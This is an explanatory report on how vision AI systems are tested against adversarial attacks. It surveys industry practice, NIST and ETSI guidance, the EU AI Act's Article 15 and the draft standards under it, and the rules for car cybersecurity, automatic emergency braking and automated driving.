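Crash tests come closest to meeting the whole definition. Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model in the EU, an approval authority must be satisfied that the model passed tests with a set speed, a set barrier and limits on the injury measurements from the dummies. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the road safety agency later buys and crashes some of them. This outside check may come after people have started driving the car.

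The analogy with crash tests is weakest on the threat model, because an attacker can look for whatever the test left out, while a concrete barrier stays the same from year to year. A vision test would therefore need more frequent revision than a crash test.

### What organisations told researchers between 2020 and 2023

The best-known early evidence comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), for which a Microsoft team interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine learning systems. At each one, the team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and twenty-two worked in fields the researchers considered security-sensitive, such as banking, healthcare and cybersecurity.

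Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems, even though one would expect such a group to be ahead of most companies. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28.) All 28 considered the security of AI important to their business, but only five claimed working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" compared with everyday threats such as fraudulent emails.

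The researchers also asked which single attack would harm each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical adversarial examples. The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. The researchers suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations had no physical products such as cars or drones. A survey of till makers or car makers might have produced different results.

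Some interviewees assumed that somebody else had dealt with the problem. Many security analysts expected common programming frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to withstand these attacks already. Ten organisations used ready-made machine learning services, and one respondent said they expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Another, an engineer, was more realistic: "I don't expect any system to be immune from spoofing". This engineer wanted to know how well the system would perform under attack and what the worst outcome could be. A good attack test would help to answer both questions.

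A later study by Grosse, Backes and colleagues (2021), *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, helps to explain these answers. They found that practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with other security threats and thought about security across whole workflows, whereas most academic work looked at individual models.

In a larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 practitioners, of whom 17.3% said they had encountered some circumvention of an AI system. Only five of the descriptions were clearly about attacks on machine learning. Three of the five concerned evasion, the altering of inputs to a trained model. One of these was about job seekers gaming a recruitment system, and the other two described image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted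 anyone had caused on purpose.

Practitioners who considered evasion irrelevant most often said that an attacker couldn't reach the system's inputs. Others pointed to their particular use or doubted that anyone would bother to attack. The first reason hardly applies to a till with a camera, because every customer chooses what to put under it. Practitioners who had encountered a circumvention reported having more protective measures, such as incident response plans. The survey can't show whether the experience prompted the measures or whether organisations with more measures noticed more attacks.

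The threat model a test should use depends partly on what access outsiders have to the system. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about this access in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. The practitioners reported that outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6%.

Outsiders were permitted no queries in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in about 15.5%, and an unlimited number in another 15.5%. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, but the attacks in eight of the eleven black-box papers that the researchers used for comparison needed a number of queries in that range. The researchers conclude that academic threat models often assume too much in the attacker's favor.

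This is a fair warning against using a white-box score to predict what customers will do, but a less convincing reason to drop white-box tests. The survey measured the access companies give, so it doesn't count a shopper who buys a second-hand till and copies its network. Also, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned third-party models. If such a model is public, a transfer attack needs no access to the finished product.

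### Newer surveys ask broader questions

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that more organisations now check their AI systems in some way. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. That 64% includes 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that did so once. About a third of organisations had no process. The survey covered 804 executives, academics and leaders from the public sector and civil society in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences*.

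Security companies have also published figures. SandboxAQ surveyed just over 100 senior security leaders in the US and EU, and BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports that 28% of their organisations had carried out a full security assessment specific to AI. In a HackerOne survey covered by IT Brief New Zealand, two thirds of respondents said they formally tested at least 61% of their AI and machine learning systems. HackerOne also announced a 28-point "AI Security Gap". It appears to have subtracted those two thirds from the 94% of organisations that were running more AI systems than a year before, although the two figures measure different things. Both companies sell security products or services, so they benefit when customers believe testing falls short.

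The three shares of 28%, 64% and two thirds can all be correct, because each survey counted something different. None measures how many developers attacked a vision system before selling it. For example, a till maker that had checked who could log in to its training server could truthfully report a security assessment without having tested its vision system on altered images.

Studies that ask specifically about adversarial machine learning are still small. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Of the eight who answered questions about types of neural network, four saw potential security issues in convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. Respondents with a security background tended to be more concerned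 about attacks, but the survey found no such link for a background in machine learning. Earlier studies suggested the same, but 12 people are too few to estimate how common concern or lack of concern is.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) links low awareness to the lack of adequate standards, which it argues leaves the security of a machine learning system still largely dependent on what its developers happen to know. The studies it cites are older, so they can't show whether awareness has risen recently. Its argument about standards would hold even if most developers knew about adversarial examples, because a buyer still couldn't tell which products came from those who did.

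### What a supplier's score has to include

A company that buys its vision model from someone else may be unable to run the most informative tests. If the till sends its photographs to a cloud service and gets back only labels and scores, the till's maker can't calculate gradients. The maker can run black-box attacks, if the service's terms allow it, or rely on results from the provider. After two respondents to the audit survey raised the problem of outside suppliers, Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th requirement, that auditors identify external models and services and state how limited access to them restricts the audit's conclusion.

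If a provider publishes a robust accuracy figure, the buyer needs to know which images, attack and budget produced it. Owotogbe and colleagues also ask auditors to report the tool, its version and its main settings.

The buyer also needs to know whether the score counts pictures that the model got wrong before the attack. *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for HEART, a software library for attack tests, calls the score "robust performance" if it includes those pictures and "adversarial performance" if it leaves them out. In the invented AutoAttack run from the previous section, robust performance is 57.7% and adversarial performance is 577/920, or 62.7%. If a rule required "60% accuracy under attack" without specifying the measure, this network would fail on robust performance but pass on adversarial performance.

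For object detectors, HEART uses mean average precision, a standard score for finding the right objects in the right places. It adds separate measures for objects that the detector invents, misses or mislabels under attack, which a single right-or-wrong score can't distinguish. The documentation also recommends reporting how performance varies with the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries. A tester could build much of a method from these instructions, but they don't specify which attacker to test against or what score counts as a pass.

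Third parties sometimes produce the results. NVIDIA, for example, ran the traffic-light attack on Google's PaliGemma 2. It could use a white-box attack because Google had released the model's parameters. Outsiders testing a closed service would be limited to query-based or transfer attacks, so a failure to break it would be weaker evidence of robustness.

### Voluntary guidance from NIST and ETSI

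NIST, the US standards institute, offers two voluntary documents relevant to attack testing. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The till maker can use its terms to write a threat model, but still has to decide which kind of shopper to defend against. The taxonomy also doesn't set a pass mark, require testing or appoint an outside checker.

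NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is more general and describes the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including reliability, safety, security and resilience. Owotogbe and colleagues say that such instruments set important expectations but don't by themselves specify what an auditor should do. They make the same point about the EU's AI Act, which, unlike the framework, imposes legal duties. The framework gives developers reasons to test but doesn't specify any of the five parts of the test.

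The European standards organisation ETSI goes further in EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, including deep neural networks. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal. Principle 3 is to evaluate threats and manage risks, so a developer who follows it should produce some kind of threat model. Principle 9 is to "conduct appropriate testing and evaluation".

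The ETSI standard is 16 pages long and covers AI systems of every kind. Principle 9 is no more than about a page, too short to set a separate attack procedure and error limit for each of tills, cars and passport gates. The standard also defines "adversarial attack" broadly enough to include poisoned training data, so a firm could test for adversarial attacks in ETSI's sense without showing its camera an altered object.

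A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to evaluate a system against the standard. It could supply part of a test method and give an outside assessor a basis for evaluation. But the standard lists it among references that may be useful and "are not required for conformance". Judging by the 13 headings, conformance mostly requires sound processes, such as documenting data, securing the supply chain and monitoring behaviour. These processes are worth having, but a company could follow all of them and still sell a till that can be fooled with a sticker.

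ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. That deadline did not apply to companies that sell vision systems, which have to follow the standard only if they claim to conform, sign a contract that requires conformity, or fall under a law that makes the standard binding.

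## What European law requires and what its standards leave open

Unlike ETSI's voluntary standard, the EU's AI Act is binding. The Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It names adversarial examples as a threat that providers of some systems must address. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The Act doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a pass mark. Lawmakers left those details to European standards, which were still unfinished in late 2026.

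### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, contains the rules on attacks. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The fruit till isn't one of them, but a camera system that flags students who take out a phone during an exam is. A student might put a patterned sticker on the phone so that the detector misses it.

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. It contains no number and specifies no test, so the exam company has to decide how many phones with stickers on them its detector may miss.

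Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". The full sentence, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, covers accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It doesn't mention cybersecurity, under which the Act addresses deliberate attacks, so a benchmark for stickered phones would have to count as one of the other metrics. Even if the Commission encouraged such a benchmark, paragraph 2 wouldn't oblige the exam company to use it.

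Paragraph 3 requires the provider's instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. A school should therefore learn something about the company's tests, but it may not be able to compare them with a rival's.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, such as a dirty lens or a flickering lamp. Providers may use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. If their systems keep learning after sale, they also have to stop biased outputs from feeding back into later inputs.

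Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. That phrase presumably includes the student with the sticker, who has permission to sit in front of the camera but not to change the system's output. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five kinds of threat: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The plain-language summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page omits "where appropriate", but a provider could use those words to argue that its product needs no such measure.

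These rules require protection but don't specify a particular test. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. One exam company might photograph 100 stickered phones and require its detector to find 95. A competitor might run PGD with a budget of 4/255 and require a robust accuracy of 40%. Each could argue that its choice was appropriate, and a school couldn't tell from the two results which product was harder to fool.

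### Terms that don't fit together

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares Article 15 with machine-learning research and identifies terms that conflict with each other or that the Act does not define.

Their analysis starts with the Act's split between robustness and cybersecurity. Researchers use "robustness" for both accidents and attacks, but the Act puts accidents under robustness, in paragraph 4, and attacks under cybersecurity, in paragraph 5. Suppose a student's phone case has a pattern that hides the phone from the detector. The failure is an error under paragraph 4 if the student bought the case for its colour, but an attack under paragraph 5 if they bought it to cheat. The detector makes the same mistake on the same image in both cases, but the provider's duty changes from making the system as resilient as possible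 to taking measures that suit the circumstances and the risks.

The Act also sets two requirements for robustness. Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of it, and paragraph 4 requires the greatest possible resilience. If one version of the detector finds 95 of 100 phones in good light and 40 in dim light, and another finds 88 and 70, the second is more resilient. But paragraph 1 also requires appropriate accuracy, and a school with well-lit exam halls would be better off with the first. The Act has no rule for ranking the two versions, which matters because hardening a network often reduces its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

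Nolte and colleagues also distinguish the system from the model. Article 15 places its duties on the system, but paragraph 5 describes adversarial examples as inputs that cause the model to make a mistake. If the detector misses a stickered phone and an invigilator spots it, the model has failed even though the system as a whole has worked. A provider could argue that the invigilator satisfies the paragraph, and an authority could reply that the provider needed a measure for the detector too. Most published robustness scores would be relevant only under the authority's reading, because they measure a network alone.

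The Act doesn't define "consistently", "lifecycle" or "model flaws" either. Consistent performance might mean the same accuracy every month, or the same accuracy in every classroom. The meaning of "lifecycle" affects how often a provider has to repeat its tests after updating a network. "Model flaws" could cover almost any weakness, including whatever makes a network vulnerable to adversarial examples.

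Most statutes contain ambiguities, and courts usually settle the ones that matter. Courts can't start settling the ambiguities in this law until its duties apply. A standard could settle many of them sooner, at least for the companies that follow it.

### Which vision systems are covered

A vision system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product that contains it. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment and migration. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. Under Section A of that annex, a system is high-risk if it is either a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The table applies these rules to seven vision systems, with the dates as amended in July 2026.

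| Vision system | Does Article 15 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that flags phones in an exam | Yes, as an education use | 2 December 2027 |
| Search for a face in recorded video | Yes, as a biometric use | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that reads medical scans | Yes, if medical device law requires an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Camera that stops an industrial saw when a hand comes near | Not directly; its requirements are to move into the machinery rules | 2 August 2028 |
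| Pedestrian detector in a car | Not directly; cars have their own approval law | – |
| Face unlocking on a phone | No, it only confirms a claimed identity | – |
| Fruit till | No | – |

The rules for the saw camera changed recently, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of the direct high-risk regime. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, the Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, and they should apply in that form by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use harmonised standards made for the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery rules.

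Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its use than on its technology. A company could sell the same object detector to a school for exams and to a shop for counting stock, and only the school's version would be high-risk. Providers can also exempt a listed system if they document their conclusion that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task.

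The till maker still has general security duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products that contain software, but the Act doesn't set an attack test for image classifiers.

The AI Act mentions adversarial testing in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. In practice, these are the most capable models, including some vision-language models. Their providers must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks, which do not include errors such as a missed phone or a misread mango.

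### Who may assess their own product

Article 43 specifies who carries out the conformity assessment, the check before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. For the exam camera, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration and puts the product on the market. Nobody outside the company has to see an attack test first, although national authorities can inspect the product later.

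The same applies to every category in Annex III except biometrics. The Commission may extend outside assessment to these other categories after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors, according to the text on SpringLex, an online edition of the Act.

Providers of biometric systems may do their own assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority, must do it. For police, immigration and asylum uses, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

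The provider of a face-search system has to submit to an outside check until the standards are finished and the Commission has accepted them. After that, the provider can choose to do the check itself. Completing the standards might therefore give providers a better test but remove independent review of the results.

If a notified body is involved and isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to run adequate tests itself. It can also demand the trained model's parameters, which would let it run a white-box attack, but only after it has exhausted other reasonable means of checking compliance.

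High-risk medical software and other Annex I products follow the assessment procedure of their own product law. A product is high-risk through Annex I only if that law requires an outside body to assess it, so an outside body takes part. But that body has no common attack procedure or error limit to apply.

### A delay caused partly by the standards

The duties were originally due on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus postponed the first group by 16 months and the second by 12. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

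The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justify the extra time on the grounds that companies faced a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected, because standards were delayed and national authorities and assessment arrangements were slow to be set up. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* likewise describes the extra time as a way to get the standards in place. But the new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, providers will have to meet Article 15 without them.

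The Act exempts systems that were on the market before the new deadline until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that, under the Omnibus, a system qualifies for the exemption if at least one unit was on the market in time. An exam company that sells its first camera in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same model to private schools for years.

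### The draft standard on cybersecurity

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but companies have good reason to follow them. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who would have to show that the product falls short. The exam company could then defend its detector by showing that it meets the standard, instead of arguing about what "appropriate" means.

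The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that work together on AI, for standards on ten subjects. Its list separates robustness from cybersecurity, as Article 15 does. Attack tests belong mainly under cybersecurity, for which a full draft exists. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, dates from May 2026 and is intended to support Article 15(5).

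Its table of contents follows the law closely. Clause 10.3 is about adversarial attacks and has a heading for each of the five verbs in paragraph 5, from "prevent" to "control". Clause 11 covers verification and testing. Within it, clause 11.5 is called "Adversarial testing" and has four parts:

- general requirements;
- identification of relevant adversarial attacks;
- test design and execution;
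- attacker knowledge assumptions.

Clause 11.8 covers red-team testing, and clause 11.9 is called "Acceptance criteria". These headings come closer to describing a required test than any earlier document in this account, matching three of its five parts: the method, the threat model and the acceptance criterion.

The draft's headings don't show whether the drafters chose the attacker and the limits or told each provider to choose them. Its page numbers show that the clause on adversarial testing is shorter than two pages, and that the acceptance criteria, which also cover the tests for poisoning and data theft, take up less than one. That is enough space for a general rule or a procedure for setting limits, but hardly enough for separate limits for exam cameras, face search and medical scans. The draft also has no normative references, so it doesn't make any other standard's test method part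 of its own requirements.

The introduction also lets a provider use alternative measures where a specific technique is not "reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies them in the technical documentation. This is sensible, because no single technique suits every kind of AI system. A rule requiring adversarial training, for example, would make little sense for a product whose maker can't retrain the part that reads images. But two providers could both comply after doing quite different things, and for the exam camera, no outsider has to judge the justification before sale. The scope does refer to "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate, so the provider's freedom depends largely on how strict those criteria are.

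The draft's definition of an adversarial example might cause trouble for vision systems. It describes an input with a "small perturbation" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour, and gives artificial noise patterns as its example. It doesn't settle whether a sticker, which changes few pixels but changes them a great deal, counts as a small perturbation. The separate definition of model evasion is wider, covering any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs, with no limit on size. A provider that tested only faint noise could try to argue that this was enough, but its case would be weak under the wider definition.

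The draft went out on 7 May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. In Germany the public could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft marks the draft "Not Harmonized" and gives 12 January 2027 as its planned publication date. On that schedule, providers won't have a finished European standard for Article 15(5) in December 2026. Publication alone wouldn't create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission reviews each standard before citing it.

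In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to deliver the AI standards by the end of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a standard that passes the enquiry can skip the final vote, and the drafters then deal with the comments in the next version. The acceptance criteria could therefore be published unchanged even if somebody pointed out in June that they were too loose.

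### The robustness standard that became a new project

The standard on robustness is much further behind. CEN and CENELEC first planned a single "trustworthiness framework" to answer five of the Commission's requests, covering logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* was a call for experts to help write the requirements on accuracy and robustness. By May 2025 the framework had separate parts, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry at the German standards institute, listed Part 2 (prEN 18229-2) as "Accuracy and robustness". A text under that title reached national bodies, and the comment period in Serbia closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

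Then the subject of Part 2 changed. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July list published by Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists Part 2 as "Transparency" and shows no part on robustness. On 4 August, DIN opened projects for a new Part 4 on accuracy and for Part 5, prEN 18229-5, on robustness. That month, the entry for Part 5 had a start date and a project number but no draft.

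The old title still appears where it can mislead. In November 2026 DIN still listed Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft edition dated January 2027, although the abstract described a standard on transparency. Before the Omnibus passed, the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, wrote a non-binding guide to robustness that gives companies prEN 18229-2 as the reference to watch. A company following this advice might order the new draft and find nothing in it about fog or faulty sensors.

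Little time remains to finish Part 5. The cybersecurity draft is expected to take about eight months from enquiry to publication. At the same pace, Part 5 would have to reach enquiry by late March 2027 to be published before the first duties apply on 2 December, and the Commission's review would take additional time. If Part 5 is not ready by then, providers will have to work out for themselves what "as resilient as possible" means.

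Neither standard is specific to one industry. Tamponi and colleagues criticized the planned standards in general for this, arguing that they focus too much on broad coverage to help providers choose tests for a particular use.

### Methods without pass marks

The international ISO/IEC 24029 series describes ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. It includes a 2021 overview of existing methods, a part on formal methods and a draft part on statistical methods. These parts could help a tester measure robustness, but they do not specify how much of it a given product needs.

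Formal methods prove mathematically that no allowed change to a particular input can alter the network's answer. When a proof succeeds, it is better evidence for that input than a failed attack. The amount of computation required limits such proofs on large networks.

Statistical methods draw conclusions from samples. The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, recommends them for exploring a wide range of inputs and for reinforcing other kinds of assessment. On their own, they can give false comfort about attackers. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 altered versions of one thumbnail at random from everything the budget allows, and the network labels them all correctly. The tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than about

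3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

of the allowed versions would fool it. That is a good result for random noise. But at a budget of eight brightness steps, 0.1% of the thumbnail's allowed versions could be as many as 10³⁷⁷⁷ pictures, and an attacker can use the gradient to find one.

Two European standards under development specifically address computer vision, according to the July list from Portail Qualité. prEN 18281 covers evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems, and prEN 18288 is a taxonomy of vision tasks. A shared taxonomy would be useful because classifiers and detectors need different metrics. Judging by its title, prEN 18281 is about accuracy, so it may standardise how to measure accuracy on unaltered images and leave attacks to the general cybersecurity standard.

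### How the regime scores

The table applies the five parts of a required test to a high-risk vision system such as the exam camera.

| Part | In the AI Act | In the standards, late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | Not specified | Draft clause on test design, not specific to vision | Missing for now |
| Threat model suited to the use | Names adversarial examples and outside attackers, but not their means | Draft clauses on relevant attacks and attacker knowledge | Partial |
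| Acceptance criterion | The provider sets thresholds in advance | Less than a page in the draft | Left to the provider |
| Legal duty | Testing before sale, plus measures against attacks where appropriate | Voluntary | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Outside check | Not for most listed uses; required for many biometric systems and Annex I products | Can make the check optional for biometrics | Depends on the product |

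The score for legal duty is the most generous. A provider that ran no attack tests could still claim to comply by arguing that attacks on its product were unlikely and that other measures were enough. That argument would be hard to defend for an exam camera, because test-takers have an obvious motive to fool it, and easier for a system that only trained staff can access.

The acceptance criterion might deserve a better score than it gets, because a provider that has fixed its thresholds in advance can't run the test first and then call any result a pass. The thresholds would be more useful if the provider had to publish its reasons for choosing them, so that a school could see why one company accepted 40% and another required 95%.

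## Rules for cars, medical devices and face recognition

The AI Act leaves cars to their own approval rules, which are older and more detailed. Some of those rules require tests on real vehicles and some require protection against attackers, but none requires testing a car's vision system by trying to fool its cameras. The US regulator of medical devices lists such attacks as a threat but leaves the tests to the manufacturer. Only face recognition has an international standard for this kind of test, in which a laboratory shows the camera a set of fakes and reports how many the system accepts.

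### Cybersecurity approval for cars

In Europe, a new car model has to meet the cybersecurity requirements of UN Regulation 155 before an authority approves it for sale. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a car security company. The text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), comes from the UN's economic commission for Europe and sets out these steps:

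1. The manufacturer obtains a certificate, valid for up to three years, that it has adequate processes for managing cyber risks.
2. It assesses the risks to the new model, considering every threat listed in an annex and "any other relevant risk".
3. It builds in protections against the risks it has identified.
4. It carries out "appropriate and sufficient testing" to check that the protections work.
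5. The approval authority, or a laboratory working for it, checks the documents and then tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks rated high.

The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer hasn't assessed the risks, protected the model or tested the protections. The regulation therefore combines a legal duty with an outside check before sale, which the AI Act doesn't do for an exam camera.

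It's less clear whether the regulation covers someone who alters a road sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, describes an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components", and someone reflecting light onto a sign doesn't touch any component of the car.

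VicOne's *What is UN R155?* counts 69 attack methods or risks in the annex, in areas such as company servers, communication channels, software updates and human error. The list includes spoofing, but there it means sending the car false messages or data. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records that when regulators discussed this entry in 2023, an expert from the engineering body SAE suggested cryptographic authentication as a good remedy. Authentication lets a car check that a message came from a genuine sender, but it can't help with a road sign, which carries no signature to check. Another entry mentions manipulating the information that a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. That is closer to the mirror, although the attacker in the example still has to tamper with the car.

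A manufacturer could still treat altered signs as another relevant risk. If it rated that risk high, the authority would probably include it in the sample it tests. If it rated the risk low, or left it out and the authority didn't object, the car could reach the market without being tested on altered signs. The manufacturer therefore has some influence over how demanding the authority's tests are.

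National authorities could close this gap themselves. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must share its assessment methods and minimum performance levels with the others through a database, and they have 14 days to comment. Italy's Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility set out its approach in a 2022 document titled *UN Regulation No. 155*. An authority could use such a document to require a test with altered signs. But countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer that disliked the test could apply in another country. A common interpretation would prevent this, and the responsible UN working party can agree one when authorities differ.

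### A braking test with a pedestrian dummy

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 sets a more precise test for a different problem. It requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians ahead. The road safety agency, NHTSA, adopted it in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

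In one of the track tests, an adult dummy crosses the road from the right:

1. A tester drives the car straight ahead at a steady speed, which can be anything from 10 to 60 km/h.
2. A moving platform carries the dummy into the car's path at 5 km/h, a walking pace, from a starting point 4 metres to the side. The tester times this so that the middle of the car's front would hit the dummy if the car didn't slow down.
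3. When the car gives its warning, the tester releases the accelerator but doesn't brake.
4. The car passes if it doesn't touch the dummy.

At 60 km/h the car travels 16.7 metres a second, and the dummy needs about 2.9 seconds to reach the middle of the car's path. The car is therefore about 48 metres away when the dummy starts to move. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, takes

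16.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 20 metres.

That leaves the car 28 metres, or about 1.7 seconds, to detect the dummy, predict that it will step into the car's path, and brake.

Testers repeat the crossing in the dark with low and high beams. In other tests, a child runs out from behind parked vehicles, an adult runs across from the left, and a pedestrian stands or walks in the lane ahead. Even this exact procedure contained an error in the scenario with the hidden pedestrian, which NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected six months after the agency adopted the rule.

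Unlike attack tests on image classifiers, the test examines the assembled car, including its brakes, and counts collisions instead of wrong labels. It lets the manufacturer choose the technology, so a car can pass with the help of radar even if its camera misses the dummy.

The test dummy always looks like an ordinary pedestrian. Testers don't put a printed pattern on its coat, shine a light into the camera, or run the test in rain or fog. A pass is therefore closer to a measure of clean accuracy than of robust accuracy. It is good evidence that a car brakes for ordinary people in clear weather, but almost no evidence of how the car behaves when someone is trying to fool it.

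The rule also has two tests for needless braking. The car drives over a steel plate lying on the road in the first and passes between two parked cars in the second. Its automatic brakes must not add more than 0.25 g of deceleration in either test. Testers could turn the first into an attack test with little new equipment. Gupta and Passerone describe AdvRoad, a method for making posters that blend into the road surface and make camera-based detectors report an object that isn't there. A tester could replace the steel plate with such a poster and keep the same speed and braking limit.

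The poster would be harder to standardise than the dummy, because pedestrians don't change in response to tests. A design that fooled one manufacturer's detector might not fool another's, though Gupta and Passerone report that AdvRoad works across several detectors. And if the rule published the official poster, manufacturers could train their networks on it and remain vulnerable to new designs.

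### Safety cases for self-driving cars

Regulators have chosen to rely less on fixed tests for self-driving cars. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two texts is a UN Regulation, which becomes binding in places that apply it, such as the EU and Japan. The other is a template that each government in a wider group, including the United States and China, can decide whether to use.

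The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary. The evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and an authority or assessor reviews it. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that the texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

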